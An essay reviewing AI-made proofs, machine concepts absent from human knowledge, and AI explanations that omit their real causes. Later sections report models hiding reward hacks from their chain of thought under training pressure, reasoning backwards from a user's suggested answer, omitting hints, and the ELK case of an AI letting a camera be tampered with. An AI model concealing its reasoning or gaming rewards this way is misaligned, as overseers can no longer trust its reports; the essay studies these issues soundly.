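*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a real solution to a mathematical problem has to be both correct and intelligible. Written in September, after OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids, it distinguishes two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a machine can check step by step. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormous logical proof without first grasping the ideas that made the theorem true, but AI has separated them. De Toffoli and Duede grant that a Lean proof secures certainty, and that an intelligible argument with gaps is at least as serious a problem as a correct proof nobody understands.

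*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, adds an argument about trust. It says proofs are special because a reader can, in principle, check the argument alone, without relying on anyone's word. This seems a weak reason to prefer intelligible proofs. Very few people can check a long paper in modern number theory, whereas anyone with an ordinary 12-core computer can rebuild the compact Lean proof in an hour or two. They do have to trust the software, but several independent checkers agree, which is better protection than most published theorems get. Usefulness is a stronger reason, because ideas help with the next problem, and so far few people can extract any from the code.

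The opposing view is that the question was whether the hypothesis is true, and the checked proof has answered it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought distilling its ideas would take years. Much mathematics needs only the answer. As Yates notes, mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true.

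Readability also protects against errors less than one might hope. Torres describes a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI and that appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. One mathematician had been reading it for months, but people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours of its release.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what counts as solving a problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving this one, leans towards De Toffoli and Duede. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, it calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expects an arduous journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the rules require publication in a refereed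 journal or similar, a wait of at least two years, and broad acceptance among mathematicians. The Institute describes the principles behind its rules as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", which in effect rules out acceptance based on the certificate alone, though a literal reading of the rules would allow it. The Institute has neither awarded nor refused the prize.

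### What the checker does not check

A certificate covers only the formal proof, not anything written about it. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the written proof and the Lean proof OpenAI released for the Navier–Stokes result do not correspond. The successful check of the Lean proof may therefore be no evidence that the written proof is correct. The Riemann proof avoided this problem at first because it had no written version. Every guide that people or language models now write brings the problem back, because an error in the guide, such as one in Rubinstein's 265 pages, would not affect the certificate.

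Lean can't check an account of how the system found the proof, because the code would compile just as well if the account were made up. Alpöge published a timeline of the discovery, with dates for the main ideas, which Claude had compiled for him after searching back through the work. He warned that where he didn't understand the mathematics, he was paraphrasing a summary by Claude that might make no sense. The map of the code lists possible matches between steps in this timeline and the Lean files, graded from clear to weak. A clear match is evidence that an idea appears in the finished proof, but not that the idea came on that date or led to the next one.

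Mathematics is unusual in having a way to certify results. Lean can certify a theorem because people can write down exactly what it claims and which steps are allowed. An endgame table can certify a chess move because seven pieces allow few enough positions to calculate them all. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from an AI system has no comparable check, and neither does a chess master who watches AlphaZero push its h-pawn with twenty pieces still on the board. Someone who misunderstands the Riemann proof is still right to believe the theorem, but the doctor may be using the explanation to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. If the explanation leaves out the deciding factor, the doctor has no certificate to fall back on.

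## Concepts the system has and people lack

A longer explanation helps only readers who have the concepts it relies on. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents the problem as two overlapping circles. One, H, contains human concepts and knowledge, and the other, M, contains the machine's. Where the circles overlap, as with king safety in chess, an explanation can use ordinary words. The concept gap is the part of M outside H, written M − H. The paper's standard example is move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both the commentators and Lee.

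A system can beat people without having concepts they lack. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: computing power, new ways of reasoning with known ideas, and knowledge that people don't have. An endgame table, for example, relies on computing power alone. They leave computing power aside and count the other two as superhuman knowledge, so their M − H includes new combinations of known ideas.

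### A description that fits too many positions

In one position from the study, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves the queen to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind this plan as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any label oversimplifies it.

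The label describes this move correctly, but a player couldn't use it to decide when to switch sides. In many positions with a weakened king, continuing the attack is right, and a player who took the label as advice would abandon those attacks too. AlphaZero plays the two kinds of position differently, a distinction the label leaves out. An explanation in existing words can therefore be roughly right and still omit what decided the move, because the nearest human term covers a different set of cases from the machine's concept.

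Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect mismatches between a system's concepts and people's even where a concept seems to be shared. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M, so that nobody assumes the unit matches the human concept in unchecked cases.

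They grant that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any concept, but they think it would be too cumbersome to use. Chess players say "fork" because explaining every time that one piece is attacking two others would be tedious. A missing concept therefore makes the length limit more severe, because someone who doesn't know the term may need a paragraph or a set of examples instead of one word.

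### Finding a concept that has no name

Schut and colleagues tried to extract concepts that people lack from AlphaZero, which is superhuman at chess, and teach them to people. They assume the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations. A direction is a list of weights *v*, one for each number in the activation *z*. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding number and adding the results gives a score, *v·z*, which should be higher where the concept is present.

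For a known concept, researchers can find *v* from positions that people have labelled. Nobody can label positions for an unknown concept, so the team used AlphaZero's search. They paired the continuation it rated best with one it rated clearly worse, and assumed that some concept accounted for the difference. They then solved this problem:

minimise Σ|*vᵢ*|, subject to *v·zₜ⁺* ≥ *v·zₜ⁻* at every step *t*.

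Here *zₜ⁺* and *zₜ⁻* are the activations *t* moves into the better and the worse continuation. Minimising the sum pushes most of the weights to zero, so *v* depends on only a few of the numbers. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the team reversed the inequality. They also added worse continuations that branch off later in the line, which makes it harder for a meaningless direction to fit by accident. To favour concepts AlphaZero learned late, they used positions where two versions of it, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

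This produced many directions, some of which represented familiar concepts or applied to only one position. The team therefore tested whether each concept was teachable. As a student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on the concept learned faster, and within 50 passes through a small set of examples they reached a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

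The test for novelty used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. The team ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and found the basic directions that make up the activations for each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it with less error than those from human games, however many directions they allowed. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates.

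"Novel" here means that a pattern is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human games, which isn't quite the same as people lacking the concept. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it is risky with little time on the clock. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, notes that people often choose safer moves for such reasons. The same caution applies to the study's general evidence that M − H exists. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and those from human games spanned 7,857, a difference of about 5 percent.

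The earlier version also reports that when the team strengthened a concept's direction in the activations, AlphaZero's network solved more puzzles involving that concept, especially if the direction had done well in other tests. The team used concepts that people had labelled, so the result supports the method in general more than it supports any of the new concepts.

### Four grandmasters before and after

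Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all won world championship titles, took part in the human test. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first looked for the best move unaided. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues published the scores without names.

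| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | +21 |

(The journal prints the last player's final score as 7 of 15, but the 6-point gain it reports and the 44 percent in the 2023 version both fit 7 of 16.)

All four players improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12 for this average and calls the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the published counts imply at least 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The average gain could still be more than twice its standard error, but a simpler check gives weaker evidence. If rises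 and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11 percent of the time. The paper calls the result a proof of concept and recommends a larger study.

### Practice, priming or a new concept

Priming is a more plausible cause of the gain than ordinary practice, because a dozen or so puzzles add very little to a world champion's experience. The players had just seen AlphaZero's solutions, which were full of quiet moves and unusual sacrifices, so they may have learned to distrust the natural move. Doing so could raise their scores even if they learned none of the concepts. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and reply that players at this level routinely look for non-obvious ideas. But these players missed three quarters of the puzzles at first, so a hint about the kind of move to look for could still have helped.

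A control group could have settled the matter, but the study describes no players who learned from unrelated AlphaZero positions before the final test. It did make this comparison for the neural students. Those trained on a concept's examples did better on new examples of it than those trained on random positions, so the examples do seem to share something teachable. But the students trained on a concept also got better at random positions, so some of what they learned was general. Researchers could check for this in people by adding puzzles on concepts that a player had not studied. If the player's score rose just as much on those, the player would have learned AlphaZero's style in general.

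The marking may also have hidden some learning. According to the 2023 version, players in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

Solving the puzzles doesn't show that a player can state the concept. The grandmasters saw no labels, and their published comments mostly concern individual moves. In one puzzle, AlphaZero puts a bishop on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had wanted to go to e3 immediately. "White provokes a weakness" is a true and familiar description of AlphaZero's plan, but it leaves out why the pawn's position matters. In one critical line, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and is better if the black pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't.

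After seeing AlphaZero's calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever because the pawn on h6 "serves as a hook" for White's pawn advance. That is a sound reason to like the move, but it doesn't explain why the queen sacrifice works. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

In another puzzle on the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They compared the concept's direction with those of known concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture", but these again describe it in existing words. If the players did learn the concept, they may know it the way native speakers know grammar, using it correctly without being able to state the rules. That would help them play, but they could not explain AlphaZero's choice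 to anyone else.

Some concepts did not transfer, including one that involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but afterwards rejected AlphaZero's move in another because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material.

### Do human concepts disappear in deep layers?

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) looked for human concepts inside a different chess network, a transformer with 270 million weights. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. This one plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, which is strong but not superhuman. The team trained probes to recognise six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge).

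Lomasov and colleagues tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18. Accuracy reached about 85 percent in the early layers but was typically between 50 and 65 percent by layer 15. Guessing would give 50 percent if positions with and without the concept were equally common. They conclude that "late layers think like aliens" and that the representations that win games diverge from human ones.

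Another possibility is that the network uses a human concept early on and then discards it. Its last layers only need to rate moves, so once an outpost has raised a move's rating, the network can keep the rating and drop the information about the outpost. A human concept could then have decided the move even though no probe could find it in layer 15. On the "alien" reading, the deep layers decide by distinctions that people don't make. Probe scores in the deep layers would be low in either case.

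An intervention could help show whether the network uses a concept or only contains information about it. Researchers could remove the direction for knight outposts at layer 5 and see whether the network stops playing outpost moves where they are best. If it does, the network was using the concept. If its moves stay the same, the probe was detecting information that the network didn't need for choosing them. Lomasov and colleagues rely on probes alone, which leaves both possibilities open.

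A low score can also mean that the probe is poor. One of the team's three types of probe reads the activations for all 79 parts of the input at once. It could match a simpler probe by ignoring all but one of them. But on standard chess positions it scored 57 to 67 percent, while the simpler probe scored 71 to 82 percent. The larger probe must have missed information available to it.

The same caution applies to the team's results on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Probes trained on standard chess did worse there, falling from 84 to 72 percent for knight outposts with the best method. Lomasov and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns, but the drop may partly reflect the probes' own reliance on such patterns.

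Results from AlphaZero are also evidence against a general rule that stronger play makes deep layers less human. Schut and colleagues tested directions for strategic concepts from the same collection of labelled positions that Lomasov's team used. In four late layers of AlphaZero, those directions ranked new positions correctly 90 to 92 percent of the time. Human concepts were therefore still readable close to the output of a much stronger player than the network Lomasov's team studied. The two networks have different designs and the teams scored their probes differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

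The AlphaZero study also provides some evidence that networks discard concepts. Directions for individual pieces were slightly less accurate in the layers that estimate who is winning. The authors suggest that a network may no longer need to represent a particular piece when it only has to produce one number.

### Does the gap grow as systems improve?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed, suggests that a superhuman system need not have concepts that people lack. It holds that the structure of the world makes some categories more useful than others, because a few summary facts about a thing often carry most of the information that matters elsewhere. For example, the temperature of a gas is more useful for most purposes than the position of each molecule. Different minds that learn to predict the same world should therefore arrive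 at similar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) provides some support. It reports that many human concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network, although its training included no human games and did not reward human-like play.

Others expect the categories that systems use, sometimes called their ontologies, to diverge from ours. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen once systems pass human level, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what a superhuman system does. They accept that the gap may have seemed to narrow as language models progressed from barely coherent paragraphs to poems and working code. They also point out that changing one word in a prompt, without changing its meaning, can drastically change a model's response.

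Superhuman ability alone doesn't show that a system has concepts people lack, because a system can also outperform people by calculating more. The sensitivity to meaningless words is better evidence, since it shows a system responding to a distinction that people don't make. But this sensitivity may be a flaw of current models that stronger ones will lack.

The evidence for convergence is also limited, because probes for known concepts can show that M and H overlap but not how much of M lies outside H. The overlap and the gap could both grow as a system learns more. Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people largely in how it weighs and combines concepts. For example, it gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, people lack a sense of when space is worth more than a pawn. The explanation "space mattered more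 here" uses only familiar words, but it wouldn't help a player judge the next position.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise, meaning they perform well on inputs that weren't in their training data. In their account, networks generalise by learning regularities in that data. Regularities make shorter descriptions possible, and a good explanation is a kind of short description.

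But something can be short without being understandable, and the paper gives compressed files as an example. It also argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks through their internal mechanisms, can't succeed unless the principle is true. That may be a good reason for researchers in the field to work as if the principle were true, but it isn't evidence for it.

The principle can also hold if there is a large concept gap today, as long as people can learn the concepts they lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a companion paper on how to teach people machine concepts. The strongest evidence against the principle would be a concept that the best people failed to learn after long and varied teaching. Players showed no gain on five of the 13 AlphaZero concepts, but they had only four examples of each and limited time.

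These results don't settle whether the gap grows as systems get stronger. Lomasov's team compared layers within one network, which gives little evidence about how a weaker network differs from a stronger one. A better test would apply the same probes and lessons to a series of increasingly strong systems.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't share. Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only the list of numbers that represents it, until a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" produces the intended kind of answer.

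To capture a machine concept, researchers had Gemma, an open language model from Google, score its own answers. They then trained a new word, "good" with a subscript M, on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for answers that were extremely good in this sense, Gemma produced ones it scored 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for the opposite. The difference is small, partly because Gemma scores most answers 4 out of 5. The text of the answers was more informative than the scores. In the tiramisu recipe example the researchers examined, the "good" answer used effusive language and the "not good" answer was a refusal.

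In a larger study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) taught a small version of Gemma new words for seven concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers. On average, the words reproduced 92 percent of the difference between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. The team then asked the model to describe each word, although it had never seen a definition. They tested each description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. Long descriptions, which another model compiled from answers to a questionnaire, reproduced 83 percent of the difference, and the best single-word synonyms reproduced 39 percent.

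The average hides some failures. For the concept of using the word "like" frequently, the new word reproduced 103 percent of the difference but the description only 32 percent. The description for wrong answers scored 127 percent but doesn't describe the concept well. It calls for random words, strings of characters and spelling mistakes, whereas the training examples were incorrect answers. People can see this mismatch because they chose the concept, but for a concept in M − H they would have only the high score to judge by.

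Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for synonyms that work on machines but make no sense to people. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, Gemma produced the synonym "lack". When the team asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Such a synonym accurately predicts how the model will respond to it, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a definition.

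Most of the concepts in this study were human ones, and the model was not superhuman at any of the tasks. One concept was closer to a machine concept: answers that a Gemini model scores as more probable than a reference answer. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for prompts with examples instead. A user can therefore ask for these answers without knowing what they have in common.

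Later work continues to use new words to control models. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) compares them with retraining as a way to steer a model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) teaches a model a word for an unwanted trait, uses that word as the prompt during further training, and removes the prompt before release. These techniques are useful, but they don't teach people what the words mean.

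### Teaching by conversation

Kim and colleagues propose dialogues to do that teaching. In their hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk introduces a concept called "super_chess_37". It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, so it sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. The idea comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can manage with help but not alone. The AlphaZero study recruited champions for the same reason. A concept that champions can learn may be far beyond a club player, so the size of the gap depends on whose knowledge H describes.

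Kim and colleagues suggest testing the learner by asking whether the concept applies to a new position and comparing the answer with the machine's. This is more direct than asking for the best move, which a player may find for some other reason. The AlphaZero researchers could run such a test with the concepts they have already found, because their inequalities determine whether a position counts as an example. Where nobody can compute the right answer, the proposal relies on results such as an improved chess rating, and gains from learning the concept are again hard to distinguish from gains from general practice.

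This proposal has no experimental results yet. Kim and colleagues expect controlled comparisons to be difficult because every conversation takes a different course. They also warn that models are poor at identifying why they perform well or badly, so a fluent teacher may explain its own concept wrongly, and is even more likely to get a separate engine's concept wrong. Marking the quizzes using AlphaZero's activations would at least show when a player had learned something other than the concept AlphaZero uses, however convincing the teacher's explanation sounded.

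## Explanations that people accept although they omit the real cause

An explanation can leave out the deciding factor even when there is room to mention it and readers have a word for it. This can happen when a system learns to give the explanations that people approve of. People can reward an explanation only for what they notice in it, and a missing cause is hard to notice.

### How approval changes what a model writes

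Developers first train a language model to continue human-written text. Then people, or a second model trained to predict their ratings, score its answers. Further training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If an answer includes an explanation, the score depends partly on how good that explanation seems.

Suppose a model recommends option B because the user seemed to favour it. It could admit this, or it could list some respectable arguments for B. Raters approve 60 percent of the admissions and 80 percent of the lists, and each round of training reproduces the approved explanations in proportion. The ratio of admissions to lists then shrinks by a factor of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 every round:

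ratio after *k* rounds = starting ratio × 0.75ᵏ.

A model that starts out giving lists and admissions equally often gives an admission 43 percent of the time after one round and about 5 percent after ten. This can happen whenever raters can't see the cause and like the lists slightly better, even if none of them wants a false explanation.

By the same arithmetic, honest explanations can become more common. If raters could tell which explanation was true, and approved 80 percent of the admissions and 60 percent of the lists, admissions would make up about 95 percent of the explanations after ten rounds. Real training is less regular, but the direction of change still depends on what the raters can check.

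### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) studies a case that raters cannot check. In an imagined vault, an AI operates many devices to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera's view and a plan, and forecasts what the camera will show. The AI searches for plans whose forecast looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow to forecast the video correctly.

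The question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" has a one-word answer, and people know what it means for a camera to show something false, so neither of the earlier sources of omission applies here.

Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers such questions. People supply the correct answers for training, using cases in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can follow everything that happens. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

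- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives its location.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

The training labels are people's conclusions, so the human simulator, which reports what people would conclude, matches every label. Training penalizes the direct translator, which reports what follows from the predictor's state, whenever its answer differs from people's conclusion. If the predictor is always right and people mislabel 200 of 10,000 cases, the translator is penalized for 200 correct answers, while the simulator receives no penalties. More careful labelling can eliminate those 200 penalties, but then the two only tie. Adding harder cases with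 human labels puts the translator further behind, because people get more of those cases wrong.

The two reporters give different answers in exactly the cases where a reporter is needed, such as when a thief fools the camera. The person watching is fooled too, so the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

If human labels can't distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator, the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues grant that translation may be the most natural way to answer, since the predictor has already computed what is going on. But a predictor might represent the world so differently from people that imitating human conclusions is easier than translating. Christiano and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is; they reject any training strategy that fails in a plausible imagined case, however rare. Their argument therefore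 shows that human labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that models trained on such labels usually become human simulators.

Several proposals try to favor honest reporters over human simulators without better labels. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or change when the predictor's state changes, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary as required but are no more truthful.

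Another entry, *ELK contest submission: route understanding through the human*, proposes making the predictor forecast the video from the reporter's answers. A human simulator would discard information that the forecast needs, so it would do worse wherever a good forecast requires superhuman understanding. This is a better idea because it tests the answers against the camera footage instead of relying on human approval. However, the forecasting task doesn't require "yes" and "no" to keep their usual meanings, so the reporter and the predictor could end up with a private code that gives excellent forecasts but misleads people.

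### Omissions in existing models

Language models already give acceptable explanations that leave out how they got their answers. In the simplest case, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had used one path to find the rough size of the sum and another to find the last digit.

The last-digit path works like a memorised table. One pattern of activity responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes results that end in 5. The same pattern appears in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model adds a journal's volume number to the year before the journal was founded to get the year of publication. In one citation, the researchers replaced the pattern with the one for two numbers that end in 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They also traced the conversation in which Claude described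 carrying and found the same paths as for the sum alone, so being asked by a person had not made Claude switch to the schoolbook method.

Claude probably picked up the false description in the addition example from its training text, so the example doesn't show that raters caused it. But raters wouldn't correct it, since any teacher would mark "carry the 1" as correct.

In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude's explanation omits the influence of the user's answer. Claude had to find the cosine of 23423, which it can't calculate unaided, then multiply it by 5. The user said in the prompt that they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which the researchers traced to the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer but presented the steps in the usual order. When the researchers changed the user's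 answer, Claude consistently reached the new number. In a similar problem that needed only the square root of 0.64, Claude did the calculation and got the right answer whatever the user had suggested.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models leave a real influence on their answers out of their stated reasoning. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to models that write a chain of thought, once without a hint about the answer and once with one. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and another was an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases on average,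 and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain these omissions. Anyone can understand "a professor thinks it's C", so a concept gap doesn't explain them either. But a model can use hints like these without writing anything down, because they need no working out. A shortcut that takes many steps would be harder to use silently, so the low percentages may not apply to it.

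Newer models still have this problem. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested four models with up to 235 billion weights and found that, before special training, the larger models were no more faithful than the smaller ones. On a standard test of general knowledge, one set of six hints in the study made OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b change its answer 35 percent of the time, and another set of six made it do so 16 percent of the time. None of these models was superhuman at the questions.

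### Training pressure on the reasoning

These measurements show that models omit causes, but not that training for acceptable text makes them do so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) provides better evidence for that, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effect of training on the chain of thought, Google analysed an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The run put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and Google looked for reward hacks, which are ways of scoring well in training without doing the task as intended.

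| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Hacking-related terms (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Open discussion of hacking fell by 61 percent, while hacking itself seems to have increased. Such discussion stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training signal was computed without access to the reasoning. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall, although the comparison is based on one pair of runs.

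The figures also show that the model still mentioned most of its hacks at the end. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Reading every chain of thought at the end would still have caught nearly two thirds of the hacks, but someone who only counted hacking-related terms would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

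The mechanism is probably the same as in the admissions example. Training that discourages a model from writing openly about a hack can lead it to leave the hack out of the text while still carrying it out.

Pressure of this kind is tempting because it can help at first. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model's reward hacks by reading its chain of thought, and that this can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs. When the researchers made such a monitor part of the reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved models. Under enough pressure, however, the models learned to write chains of thought that hid their intent. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, concludes from this result that developers should train only on final outputs, never on the text they use to detect misbehaviour.

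Companies have found the rule hard to follow. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure alone doesn't show that those models' reasoning became less open. Redwood Research also notes that OpenAI seems to have kept its chains of thought out of training rewards, and that its models are quite willing to state an intent to misbehave. This fits the Google result, but the companies' models differ in many other ways.

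### What readers take from the text

If a chain of thought contains the deciding step, a reader still has to recognise it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought affect later ones. They used 30 texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while correctly solving 15 grade-school maths problems.

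To find the real dependencies, the team deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again, with randomness switched off. If the new version differed clearly in meaning, the later sentence depended on the deleted one. A language model compared the meanings, and the team reviewed 200 of its judgments and found no mistakes. They then showed people the text up to the later sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which mattered. They also showed how the model continued without that sentence.

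Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 such questions. They averaged 29 percent correct, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best reader scored 48 percent. A technical background, frequent use of AI and extra time on a question made no measurable difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct only about 40 percent of the time. Readers scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21 percent on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing.

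Levy and colleagues conclude that people perceive a story in these texts that doesn't match how the model uses them. One of their examples suggests a milder reading. In the problem, a runner does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." Someone looking for the earlier sentence that led to this one would naturally choose the one that repeats the distances from the problem. Deleting that sentence changes nothing, presumably because the model can still get the distance from the problem itself. But deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" makes the model start to write what it should find first.

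The study shows that readers can't tell from the text which sentences would change the next step if deleted, and that agreement among readers is a poor guide. It doesn't show that they misunderstand why the model reached its answer. A reader who picks the sentence about distances may understand where the 60 came from. The deletion test misses a cause when the model has the same information elsewhere, and it counts a change in the order of steps even if the final answer stays the same.

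### People's accounts of their own choices

People also give convincing reasons that cannot have been the cause. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, participants looked at the chosen photograph again and explained their decision. In a few trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected.

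Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards. In the other cases, they explained a choice they had not made. Some pointed to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. They found that explanations given after swaps were about as specific, emotional and certain as those given after ordinary trials, so a listener could not have used those qualities to pick out the invented reasons.

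A later experiment shows that people have better access to their choices than this suggests. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) repeated the procedure, but had an expert interviewer help participants describe some of their decisions in detail. With this help, participants detected 80 percent of the swaps. The result shows that an unaided explanation can leave out things the person is able to recall. It doesn't prove that participants knew their real reasons, because the interview may have just fixed the chosen face in their memory.

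The explanations are not always pure invention. A participant cannot have chosen a face for its earrings if it had none, but one who praises a friendly expression may be naming something that both faces had and that did affect the choice. A plausible report can mix real reasons with invented ones, and a listener cannot tell which are which from the report alone.

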